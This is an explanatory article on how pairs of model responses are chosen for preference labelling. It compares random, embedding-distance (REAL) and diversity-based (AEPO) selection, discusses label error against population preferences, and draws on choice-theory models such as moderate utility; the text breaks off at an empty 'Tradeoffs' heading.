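# Choosing which response pairs to label: effects on label quality and agreement with population preferences

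## What is a preference label supposed to tell us?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater, either a person or an AI model, judged better. Developers of large language models use millions of these labels because a model trained only to predict text often gives unhelpful or unsafe answers. They ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

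Generating responses costs much less than labeling them, so someone has to choose which two of a model's many responses to a prompt the rater will see. The usual method is to pick them at random. In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed picking the two whose embeddings (vectors of numbers that a model computes to represent texts) are farthest apart. They expected these pairs to be less ambiguous and to get fewer wrong labels. To judge this proposal, we first need to decide what counts as a wrong label, which isn't obvious.

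### From prompt to label

To make a preference dataset, a developer collects prompts, has a model write several responses to each, selects a pair, and asks a rater which is better. Each row of the dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a label.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference labels for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors were hired to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the researchers didn't have to choose which pairs to label. But the comparisons from one ranking were highly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into a single dataset, their model overfitted after one pass, so they had to process each prompt's comparisons together. A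 developer who buys only one comparison per prompt avoids this problem but has to choose one of the 6 to 36 pairs.

### What training does with the labels

One common use of the labels is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a single response and returns a score. Raters never supply scores, so the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, then

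P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A difference of about 0.4 gives the higher-scoring response a 60% probability, and a difference of about 2.2 gives it 90%. Adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, because only differences matter. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

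Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a response's score can be computed from the language model itself, as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under that model and its probability under a fixed reference model. Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that the developer can minimise directly on labelled pairs. Minimising the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. However, *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin and colleagues, 2024) found that the preferred response can itself become less probable while the loss keeps improving. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*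 (2025), the probabilities of both responses often fall.

Both methods treat a label as evidence about the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, argue that this probability is the basic information in comparison data, however the labels were produced. Bradley–Terry further assumes that these probabilities can be derived from a score for each response, which can be false. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores will reproduce their choices. Training still returns the scores that fit most closely, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

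### Whose preference?

The population preference, p, is the share of a stated population that prefers one response in a pair to the other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat a single label as a random draw from this population. If 70% of people prefer the first response, a label from one randomly chosen, attentive person favours it with probability 0.7.

Because raters also get tired, Liu, Wang and colleagues add a second number, η, for the share of pairs a rater examines carefully, and assume that the rater picks at random on the rest. The chance of a label for the first response becomes ηp + (1 − η)/2. If a rater is careful 80% of the time, a p of 0.9 becomes 0.82 in the labels, and a p of 0.6 becomes 0.58. Carelessness pulls every pair towards an even split, and the shift is far larger when people mostly agree.

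The meaning of p depends on which population it refers to, and the common datasets draw on different populations. The InstructGPT contractors had passed a screening test, and they were not the customers who had written most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor might misread what a customer wanted. To check whether preferences carried over between contractors, they trained reward models on four-fifths of the contractors. The models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors they had been trained on. That is a small loss, but the test did not measure how well the models predicted customers' preferences.

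*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as a record of annotators' choices and the Stanford Human Preferences data as drawn from Reddit posts and community votes. Each Reddit label compares two vote totals, so it cannot be treated as a single random draw. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) drew on 1,500 crowdworkers and included samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that people within each country differed widely in the responses they chose.

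Which of two replies the majority prefers can depend on the population. Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and two replies, one that speaks of faith and one that is secular. If 80% of a religious community but only 30% of a secular community prefers the reply that speaks of faith, the same label for the secular reply goes against the majority in the religious community and agrees with it in the secular one.

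### Three kinds of agreement

Even for a fixed population, "label quality" can mean several things. If raters are attentive and drawn independently from the population, the probability that one label matches the population's majority is m, the larger of p and 1 − p. A label error is a label that goes against the majority, so its probability is 1 − m.

Inter-rater agreement is the chance that two raters give the same pair the same label. If a fraction p of the population prefers the first response, two randomly chosen raters both choose it with probability p² and both choose the second with probability (1 − p)², so the total is p² + (1 − p)². This is lower than m, the fraction who hold the majority preference, unless the population is unanimous or evenly split.

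Developers and researchers sometimes collect three labels for a pair and keep the majority choice. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* when they compared finished models. The vote matches the population's majority when at least two of the three raters side with it. If each rater does so independently with probability m, the vote matches with probability m³ + 3m²(1 − m).

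| Population preference p | One label matches the majority | Two raters agree | Majority of three matches the population's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 52% | 64.8% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% | 84.4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 97.2% |

Pair selection could therefore matter a great deal. If careful raters label 1,000 pairs with p = 0.9, about 100 labels will go against the majority. If the same raters label 1,000 pairs with p = 0.6, about 400 will, even with the same pay and instructions. Adding raters is an inefficient fix for the second batch. Collecting three labels per pair and taking the majority vote raises accuracy only from 60% to 64.8%, and it would take about forty raters per pair to reach the 90% that one rater achieves on the first batch.

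How often labelers agree with each other doesn't determine how often their labels match the majority preference. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but this doesn't mean that 27.4% of their labels were wrong. If contractors chose the majority's preferred response with the same probability p on every pair, that agreement rate would imply a p of about 0.84, so about 16% of labels would be wrong. The agreement rate would be about the same if the contractors were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, but a label would then match the majority only about 73% of the time, counting an even split as half right. Under these assumptions, between 73% and 84% of labels match the majority, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

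Checking raters against an expert is also difficult because careful people can prefer different responses. If a share p of the raters' population and a share q of the experts' population prefer the first response, a careful rater and a careful expert agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, they agree only 42% of the time, less than the 50% expected from chance. Liu, Wang and colleagues also estimated p across several public datasets, mostly with the help of trained preference models. Most values were near one half in the PKU dataset, while most pairs in the Skywork dataset had a clear favorite. Even under generous assumptions, an auditor would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels to tell a careful rater from a careless one with reasonable confidence on PKU and two similar datasets, but far fewer on Skywork.

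### When a label goes against the majority

A p of 0.6 can describe two different groups of people. In one, 60% firmly prefer the first response and 40% firmly prefer the second. In the other, everyone is unsure and would pick the first response 60% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one anonymous label per person can't distinguish the two groups. Asking each person twice can, because people in the divided group always repeat their answer, while an unsure person repeats theirs only 52% of the time, which is how often two strangers would agree.

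Some of the unsureness is probably real. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same pairs several times over as much as two weeks. On average people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case for each patient was mixed. The rate may well differ for chatbot replies, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, expect the same thing in preference data, at least where the question is ambiguous or touches on values. They describe a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference, and warn that other raters have no preference and answer because the task requires it.

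Forced choice hides ties by recording them as preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that, when very long texts are excluded, raters declared a tie in 26% of annotations in MultiPref, a dataset that allows ties and has four separate annotations for each pair.

Here, a label error means a label that contradicts the preference of the whole human population, a definition from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues. They note that one annotator's own preference may be the cause, so a person in the minority who reports an honest taste produces a label error without making a mistake. Other labels are mistakes in the ordinary sense. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, and another, correctly as of its last update, named Cyril Ramaphosa. A rater who preferred the first answer probably slipped or did not know the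 right one. The label alone does not show whether a rater made a mistake or has different tastes.

### Distance, quality gap and clarity

The proposal to label dissimilar pairs links three quantities that don't always rise and fall together. Embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings, and it measures how different the texts are according to the embedding model. The quality gap is the difference in how good the responses are, which developers usually estimate with a reward model or an AI judge. Clarity is how far p is from one half, so p is near zero or one for a clear pair and near one half for a close pair.

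Even if the two South African answers differed only in a single name, most informed raters would still choose the same one, so they would be a clear pair with a small distance. The religious and secular condolences differ in vocabulary and content, but they are a close pair if a mixed population splits evenly between them, as it might.

Quality gap and clarity are harder to distinguish, because under Bradley–Terry one determines the other. A gap of 2.2 between the population's scores for two responses corresponds to a p of 0.9. But nobody has those scores, so the gap has to be estimated from another source. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for instance, rates a pair as difficult when a DPO-trained model assigns its two responses similar scores. A model that learned from other people, or learned badly, may give very different scores to responses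 on which the population is split. Expert judgments may differ from the population's too. Doctors might find one of two medical answers far better while patients are evenly divided.

The link between distance and clarity is a guess about how people judge. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues remarked that their comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, "especially for pairs of similar outputs". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues assume the link when they call the most similar pair "hard" and the least similar one "easy". The guess is appealing in practice because a developer can compute embedding distance before any person, judge or reward model has assessed the responses, while even a rough estimate of p requires many people's judgments.

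## How are pairs chosen by similarity?

Choosing pairs by similarity requires a measure of how alike two responses are and a rule for picking a pair. The measure is usually the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and falls as they diverge. The methods below differ in which model computes the embeddings and which criteria they use besides similarity.

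### The REAL method

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues start with K responses to a prompt, written by a language model or collected from the internet. They run each response, without its prompt, through the model they plan to align. A language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector called a hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. For a response of L tokens, they average the last layer's hidden states:

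embedding = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L.

They then compute the cosine similarity of all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, choose one pair, and ask a rater to label it. With 16 responses, they compute 120 similarities and collect one label. The computation takes 16 short passes through a model, which cost little compared with a rater's time.

Zhang and colleagues compare four rules for choosing the pair:

- **Easy:** the pair with the lowest cosine similarity.
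- **Hard:** the pair with the highest cosine similarity.
- **Centroid:** the k-means algorithm splits the responses into two clusters, and the pair consists of the response nearest the center of each cluster.
- **Random:** any pair, with equal probability.

The researchers thought that similar responses might teach a model a more precise boundary between good and bad answers, but that raters would probably mislabel more of them. They designed the centroid rule as a compromise.

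Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B, and C, with cosine similarities of 0.95 for A and B, 0.60 for A and C, and 0.55 for B and C. The hard pair is AB and the easy pair is BC. For the centroid rule, k-means groups A with B and puts C in its own cluster. The center of the first cluster is the midpoint between A and B, so both are equally close to it. The centroid pair is therefore either AC or BC, depending on how the software breaks the tie.

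The same thing happens with any three responses. The best split always groups the two closest ones, so the centroid rule excludes the hard pair and picks one of the other two, one of which is the easy pair. Zhang and colleagues note this overlap. Their main test of the centroid rule used Reddit data in which most prompts had three responses and the rest had four. Centroid pairs gave the best training results, but with so few responses this is weak evidence that cluster centers are a good choice when K is large.

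### Why leave out the prompt?

Zhang and colleagues embed each response without its prompt, even though people judge a response as an answer to a question. They do this to keep the embeddings stable, because DPO training changes the model and can also change its embeddings. In an example they plotted, the embedding of a prompt and response together shifted visibly over six checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), while the embedding of the response alone barely moved. They also followed 20 response pairs over six checkpoints, and the distribution of cosine similarities stayed the same. They concluded that a developer can choose all the pairs before training and never recompute the similarities.

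Twenty pairs is a small sample. Also, the method chooses pairs by their similarity ranking within each prompt, and that ranking can change even if the overall distribution stays the same.

It's also unclear how much stability matters. If the developer chooses dissimilar pairs to avoid wrong labels, the pair's difficulty for the rater matters most, and that doesn't change as the model trains. The developer could compute similarities once, with or without the prompt, and then buy the labels. Stability matters more if dissimilar pairs help because the model learns more from them.

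Leaving out the prompt does keep its tokens from making all the responses look alike. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden states of the prompt's tokens are the same whichever response follows. If a prompt has 300 tokens and each response has 100, three-quarters of the hidden states in each average would be identical. A developer could instead give the model the prompt but average only over the response's tokens. That would help with replies such as "the second one", whose meaning depends on the question.

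### When each prompt has only one pair

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has two responses per prompt, so each prompt has only one possible pair. Zhang and colleagues instead ranked all the pairs in the dataset from most to least similar. They called the more similar half hard and the less similar half easy, and drew a random half for comparison. They measured similarity using embeddings from the model being trained, so a pair could count as easy for one model and hard for another.

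In this variant, dropping a pair also drops its prompt. Two correct answers to "What is the capital of Peru?" will probably be close together, while two bedtime stories will probably be far apart, so the easy half is likely to contain more open-ended requests. If a model trained on the easy half does better, the prompts may be the reason. The researchers raise this possibility and point to their Reddit experiment, in which they used every rule to choose pairs from the same prompts.

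The Reddit data, SHP2, has a different limitation. Zhang and colleagues first removed pairs in which the higher vote score was less than 1.5 times the lower. For example, they would drop a pair scoring 30 and 25 but keep one scoring 30 and 15. A developer with unlabeled responses can't filter this way because there are no votes. Because of the filter, the four rules chose among pairs that already had a fairly clear winner, which probably left less room for embedding distance to reduce label errors.

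### Diverse and representative responses

*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (Jinnai and Honda, 2025) also uses embedding distance to choose responses before labeling. Its method, annotation-efficient preference optimization (AEPO), selects two responses that are far from each other but close to the rest of the candidates.

Choosing pairs by similarity assumes that similar texts probably deserve similar scores. A label on a typical response is then informative about many more unlabeled responses than a label on an unusual one. The two responses in a pair should also differ from each other. Otherwise, any third response is about equally similar to both, and knowing which of the two won doesn't help estimate its score.

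When AEPO chooses two responses from N candidates, it picks the pair with the highest value of

λ · d(y₁, y₂) − m(y₁) − m(y₂).

Here d is the embedding distance, and m(y) is the sum of a response's distances to all the other candidates, divided by N. The developer sets λ, and a higher value gives more weight to diversity.

With three candidates, AEPO always selects either the easy pair or the hard pair. If S is the sum of the three distances, then m(y₁) + m(y₂) equals (S + d(y₁, y₂))/3, and the formula simplifies to (λ − 1/3) · d(y₁, y₂) − S/3. AEPO therefore selects the most distant pair when λ is above 1/3 and the closest pair when λ is below 1/3.

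The methods choose different pairs when there are more candidates. Suppose a user asks for a holiday suggestion and the model writes 100 responses. Fifty recommend Lisbon, 49 recommend Prague, and one is a refusal. The distance is 0.1 between two responses that recommend the same city, 0.6 between responses that recommend different cities, and 0.8 between the refusal and any other response.

| Pair | Embedding distance | AEPO value, λ = 0 | AEPO value, λ = 1 |
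|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon and Lisbon | 0.1 | −0.702 | −0.602 |
| Lisbon and Prague | 0.6 | −0.707 | −0.107 |
| Lisbon and refusal | 0.8 | −1.143 | −0.343 |

REAL's easy rule chooses a pair that includes the refusal. The rater will probably find that pair easy to label, but the label won't help the model learn which suggestions people like. AEPO with λ = 1 and the centroid rule both choose Lisbon and Prague. With λ = 0, AEPO chooses two nearly identical Lisbon responses, and once λ exceeds about 2.2, it also chooses a pair that includes the refusal. In general, the more responses a developer generates, the more likely the most distant pair is to include an odd response.

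Jinnai and Honda had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write up to 128 responses per prompt and compared all possible pairs (8,128 for 128 responses). They took embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2, a separate model trained to compare sentences. In most experiments, a reward model supplied the labels in place of people.

The first version of Jinnai and Honda's *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports results on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Models trained on random pairs beat the starting model 57–58% of the time, according to a second reward model. AEPO reached 60.3% with λ = 1 but only 55.3% with λ = 0, so choosing typical responses without regard to diversity was worse than choosing at random. With λ = 1, AEPO also beat random pairs on harmlessness prompts, by 71.6% to 68.3%. On helpfulness prompts it led by only 62.1% to 61.5%,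 and it was slightly behind according to a third reward model.

These gains are modest, and they don't show that diverse pairs reduce human error, because a reward model isn't subject to fatigue and gives the same response the same score every time. The gains may have come from more informative comparisons, as Jinnai and Honda expected, or from choosing pairs on which different reward models tend to agree. The 2025 version assumes human labels are correct and leaves labeling errors to future work. REAL and AEPO both favor dissimilar responses, but for different reasons, so evidence for one reason doesn't necessarily support the other.

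These experiments mainly compared AEPO with West-of-N, which labels all N responses and trains on the best and the worst. AEPO instead uses distance to choose which responses to label. With all 128 responses labeled for every prompt, West-of-N reached a 67.3% win rate on AlpacaFarm, far above AEPO, but it needed 64 times as many labels. When Jinnai and Honda gave both methods the same number of labels, West-of-N could cover only one prompt in 64, and its win rate fell to 52.9%.

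Other methods estimate the quality gap directly. For example, the active preference learning method tested in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) selects pairs whose responses differ most in the implicit reward that DPO assigns them.

### Llama 3's filter

Zhang and colleagues cite Llama 3 as a precedent because Meta filtered out similar responses, though they say Meta gave no technical details. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a rather different approach from REAL's.

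For each prompt, Meta showed annotators two responses from different models. The annotators chose one and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. For training, Meta kept the pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarded "samples with similar responses". "Similar" probably refers to the pairs rated only slightly or marginally better. If so, Meta filtered by how strongly annotators preferred one response, and would have discarded two very different texts of about equal quality.

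This filter also runs after labeling, so it saves no annotation work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a filter based on cosine similarity, but for a different dataset, the example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning. Meta grouped those conversations by their embeddings and removed any that were too close to ones it had already kept. This removes near-duplicates across the dataset, which is a different task from choosing two responses to the same prompt. Llama 3 is a precedent for training on strong preferences, but at most weak support for choosing pairs by embedding distance. Using two different models may well have made the responses less alike, but Meta didn't measure how similar they were.

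### What embedding distance misses

A clear pair, like the two answers about South Africa's president, can have a small embedding distance partly because averaging dilutes a single decisive word. Suppose two 200-token replies about a child's medicine are identical except that one says 5 ml and the other says 50 ml. The number contributes only one or two vectors to each average, and its effect on the vectors after it is probably small. The embeddings will be nearly identical, so REAL would classify the pair as hard.

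Two equally good poems may be very dissimilar. REAL would classify them as an easy pair, though a rater might struggle to choose between them.

There is some direct evidence that embeddings handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other gave her 5%. Across 13 embedding models, the question's embedding was closer to the correct answer only 54% of the time on average, when chance would give 50%. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and older types averaged 51%. These results show that embedding models often fail to represent what makes one of the answers wrong. However, the test compared answers with questions and not with each other, so it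 doesn't measure the distance between two doses.

Negation causes a similar problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which BERT and other language models were poor at distinguishing statements from their negations. For example, "You can take these two drugs together" and "You can't take these two drugs together" differ by one word but give opposite advice.

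Length can affect distance even when the subject matter stays the same. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and measured the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. They embedded the comments by averaging last-layer hidden states, as REAL does, but used a different model, DeBERTa-v3. The average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150.

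This could be a serious problem for the version of REAL that ranks pairs across prompts. If short responses tend to lie farther apart, the easy half will contain more of them, and comparing easy with hard pairs will partly mean comparing short with long responses. Liu and Shu didn't test the models that Zhang and colleagues used, so the size of the effect in REAL is unknown. Using an embedding model trained to compare sentences doesn't always solve the problem. Similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with one such model, BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with all-mpnet-base-v2, the model used in AEPO.

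A developer could reduce the effect by ranking pairs only against others of similar length. Liu and Shu corrected their measure in a similar way, computing similarity separately within five length bands. Subtracting the average embedding from every vector, another common fix, worked less well. With DeBERTa, similarity after the subtraction was high for very short and very long comments and low for those in between.

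Long replies may have similar embeddings because they cover several subjects, rather than because they are long. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) reports that combining many token vectors into one makes the embeddings of different texts more similar, and that changes of subject within a text predict this effect better than length does. For example, the embedding of a long reply that covers symptoms, diet, exercise and when to see a doctor may mostly represent general health advice. Two such replies could have similar embeddings even if one contains a dangerous paragraph.

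### Similar meaning and similar appeal

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) distinguishes semantic similarity from preferential similarity. Two texts are semantically similar if they discuss the same thing in similar terms, and preferentially similar if the same people would agree with both.

In one example, a person writes that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding model gives this statement a similarity of 0.87 to a version that changes "legal" to "illegal" and says religion does have a place. It gives only 0.82 to a statement that expresses the original view in different words.

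Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting cosine similarity into two parts, one from the opinions and values in a text and the other from its wording and style. In everyday writing the two are usually correlated, because people who share an opinion often express it in similar ways. Cosine similarity can therefore appear to predict preferences when it is mostly measuring shared vocabulary.

They tested this on 11 datasets from surveys and online discussions in which people wrote their own opinions and judged other statements. Embeddings contained some information about preferences. In datasets where people voted to approve or reject statements, they approved the statements closest to their own text about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant ones. When a person had judged two statements differently, four standard models placed the preferred one closer to the person's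 own text 58–65% of the time.

The researchers then made 875 harder cases by having GPT-4o rewrite each person's text twice, once with the same opinion in new words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. The best of the four models placed the rewrite with the same opinion closer to the original 48.3% of the time. The all-mpnet-base-v2 model did so only 8.2% of the time, so it usually treated the opposite opinion as more similar. That model was the least affected by length, which suggests that fixing one weakness of an embedding doesn't necessarily fix another.

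Blair and colleagues fine-tuned the best model on 750 artificial examples of the same kind, which raised its accuracy from 48.3% to 80.0% on the hard cases but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on the real judgments. They then had GPT-4o classify a sample of 913 remaining errors. It attributed 61% to surface similarity, 20.5% to people having written too little to reveal their views, and 16.9% to subtle differences in values. An AI model's classification is only a rough guide, but it suggests that wording was still the most common cause of error after training designed to remove its influence.

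The original embeddings seem to contain more information about preferences than cosine similarity extracts. When the researchers used people's votes on a topic to learn which directions in the embedding space mattered, accuracy on the real judgments reached 77.6%. This approach needed about 50 labeled comparisons to outperform the fine-tuned model. A developer who already has some labels might therefore build a better distance measure for choosing which other pairs to label, though results from statements about abortion or the minimum wage may not hold for chatbot responses.

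However, a better measure of preferential similarity wouldn't necessarily find clear pairs. After learning from votes on the topic, the model gave the "legal" and "illegal" statements a similarity of −0.74, which correctly placed them far apart because different people agree with each. But an evenly divided population would split about equally over which one it prefers, as with the religious and secular condolences. REAL needs pairs on which most people prefer the same response, but a large distance can mean that people disagree, even in an embedding that represents opinions well.

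## Should dissimilar responses be easier to compare?

The argument for labeling dissimilar pairs has three premises:

1. Responses that are far apart tend to differ more in quality.
2. A larger quality gap makes the judgment less ambiguous.
3. Less ambiguous judgments match the population's majority more often.

Zhang and colleagues expect similar pairs to get more wrong labels, based partly on contrastive learning, a way of training embeddings in which a model learns to place matching items close together and other items far apart. The model learns the most from similar items labeled as non-matching, but these labels are also the most often wrong, because some of the items do match.

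The analogy with contrastive learning is loose. There, the label records whether two items match, so strong similarity is direct evidence that a "non-matching" label is wrong. A preference label records which response is better, and similarity alone is not evidence about that. Similar responses get more wrong labels only if raters find it harder to tell which one is better.

### Do distant responses differ more in quality?

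If small changes in an embedding always go with small changes in quality, two responses that are very close together must be about equally good. Two distant responses can differ a lot in quality, but they don't have to. On average, the difference in quality should still grow with distance, with exceptions such as the two equally good poems. The assumption can also fail, as with the two medicine doses.

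Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found some support for the premise. They compared a language model's hidden states for pairs of samples, each a prompt with a response. The more similar the hidden states were, the closer the scores a reward model gave the two samples. Hidden states were also less similar when people had preferred one sample and rejected the other than when both had the same label, especially in deeper layers.

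However, the samples in a pair came from different prompts, and the hidden states covered the prompts too, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between prompts. REAL compares two answers to the same prompt. Also, reward models are built from language models, so they may give similar texts similar scores even where people would see a large difference.

Data from people suggest that ordinary embeddings are only a rough guide to how similarly people respond to two texts. *semanticfa* (2026) compared the embeddings of 50 personality questionnaire items with the answers of 874,434 people. Across all 1,225 pairs of items, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.46 with the similarity of people's answers. But the embeddings barely distinguished opposite items from items about different traits. Items that measured the same trait in opposite directions had an average similarity of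 0.58, although people's answers to them had an average correlation of −0.34. Items about different traits had an average similarity of 0.57, and people's answers to them were nearly uncorrelated.

Blair and colleagues found a related weakness in standard embeddings. The similarity between a statement and a person's own writing predicted that person's rating of the statement, on a scale from 0 to 6, much better after the researchers adapted the embeddings to preferences. Dissimilar responses probably differ more in quality on average, but the relationship may be weak with standard embeddings.

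### Does a larger gap make the choice clearer?

Many theories of choice assume that options are easier to compare when their utilities differ more. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), for example, represents the ease of a comparison by the absolute difference in utility, on the grounds that people find it easier to rank options when they strongly prefer one.

There is good evidence that larger differences make options easier to compare when the options differ in only one way. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people simple gambles with fixed odds and varied the prize. As the prize grew, people accepted more often, and the acceptance rate followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Judgments of loudness and weight produce curves of much the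 same shape, as does the Bradley–Terry formula.

When options differ in several ways, the gap in value between them predicts choices less well. If choices depend only on this gap, they should satisfy a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Under that assumption, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two, so people should choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

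People often break this rule. Rieskamp and colleagues report violations in 25% of the possible triplets in a study of monetary gambles, 26% in a study of gambles for cigarettes, and 46% in a study that asked people which celebrity they would rather talk to for an hour. Some of these violations may be chance, because researchers estimate each probability from a limited number of choices. But there is also a pattern, which three gambles with nearly equal expected values illustrate:

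- **A:** a 29% chance of $3.
- **B:** a 5% chance of $17.50.
- **C:** a 9% chance of $9.70.

People chose A over B 59% of the time and B over C 72% of the time, but A over C only 51% of the time. B and C have similar odds, so people can concentrate on the prizes, and B's $17.50 looks much better than C's $9.70. To choose between A and C, they have to weigh better odds against a bigger prize. Similarity can make a choice clearer because it lets people ignore what the options have in common.

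### When similar options are easier to compare

Suppose someone can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. A travel agent then offers the Paris trip with a small cash bonus. The customer will obviously prefer Paris with the bonus to Paris without it, but will probably still hesitate between Paris with the bonus and Rome. If the original trips are equally attractive, the difference in value is the same in both comparisons, but the similar options are easier to compare.

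*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) discusses a 1969 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed the same effect. They asked prison inmates which of two rectangles had the larger area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and inmates comparing them chose each half the time. A third rectangle was larger than both by the same small amount and had nearly the same shape as one of them. The inmates correctly chose the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the shapes differed.

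Dissimilar responses may still usually have larger quality gaps, but these results show that at a fixed gap, dissimilarity makes a comparison harder. An informed rater can easily judge the two answers about South Africa's president if they differ only in the name, but may find it harder if the correct answer also differs in structure and tone and has more detail.

### Adding distance to the model of choice

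The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, includes this effect. The probability of choosing option i over option j is

ρ(i, j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)).

Here u is the value of an option, d is the distance between the two options, and F is an increasing function that converts the ratio into a probability. F(0) is one half, so when two options have equal value, people choose each one half the time. If the value difference stays the same and the distance doubles, the ratio halves and the probability moves closer to one half.

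Bradley–Terry is a special case in which every pair has the same distance, so it has no distance term. If distance does affect choices, a reward model trained with Bradley–Terry will treat that effect as a difference in quality. For example, if a developer fitted Bradley–Terry scores to equal numbers of choices from each of the three pairs of rectangles, the rectangle that lost 85% of its comparisons with the larger one would score lower than the rectangle of equal area that lost 67%. The model would predict that people choose the second of these over the first 57% of the time, when they actually split evenly.

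He and Natenzon proved that, for any finite set of options, the moderate utility model can fit the choice probabilities with some combination of u, d and F if and only if those probabilities are moderately transitive. Moderate transitivity means that if people choose i over j and j over k at least half the time, they choose i over k more often than the lower of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. If the first two rates are 60% and 80%, the third must be above 60%, while strong transitivity requires at least 80%.

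The rectangles meet this condition, because 67% is above 50%. He and Natenzon describe a lottery experiment with 21 Caltech students whose choices also meet it. The experimenters adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery until each student found them about equally attractive. They then added a third lottery with a slightly better prize and slightly better odds than the low-risk one. Students chose the third lottery over the similar low-risk lottery 95% of the time, but over the high-risk one only 78% of the time.

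No choice of values and distances lets the model exactly reproduce the example with three gambles, because people chose A over C 51% of the time, which is below the 59% for A over B. He and Natenzon quote an earlier review that found a few exceptions of this kind but far more violations of strong transitivity.

The theorem guarantees only that some measure of distance fits the choices, so researchers still have to work out which observable features determine it. For lotteries, He and Natenzon found that the distances implied by people's choices agreed with ordinary geometric distances between the prizes and odds. Whether embedding distance works as well for responses has to be tested.

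Some methods for training on preference labels assume that similar responses are harder to tell apart. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that requires a smaller margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses when their embeddings are close. *APLOT* (2025) treats similarity and a small reward difference as separate sources of difficulty, and requires a larger margin when a pair has both. These methods address pairs that are hard for a model to distinguish, which may not be the pairs that are hard for a person. The rectangle experiment suggests that, at a given quality gap, similarity can make responses easier for people to compare.

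### Tradeoffs

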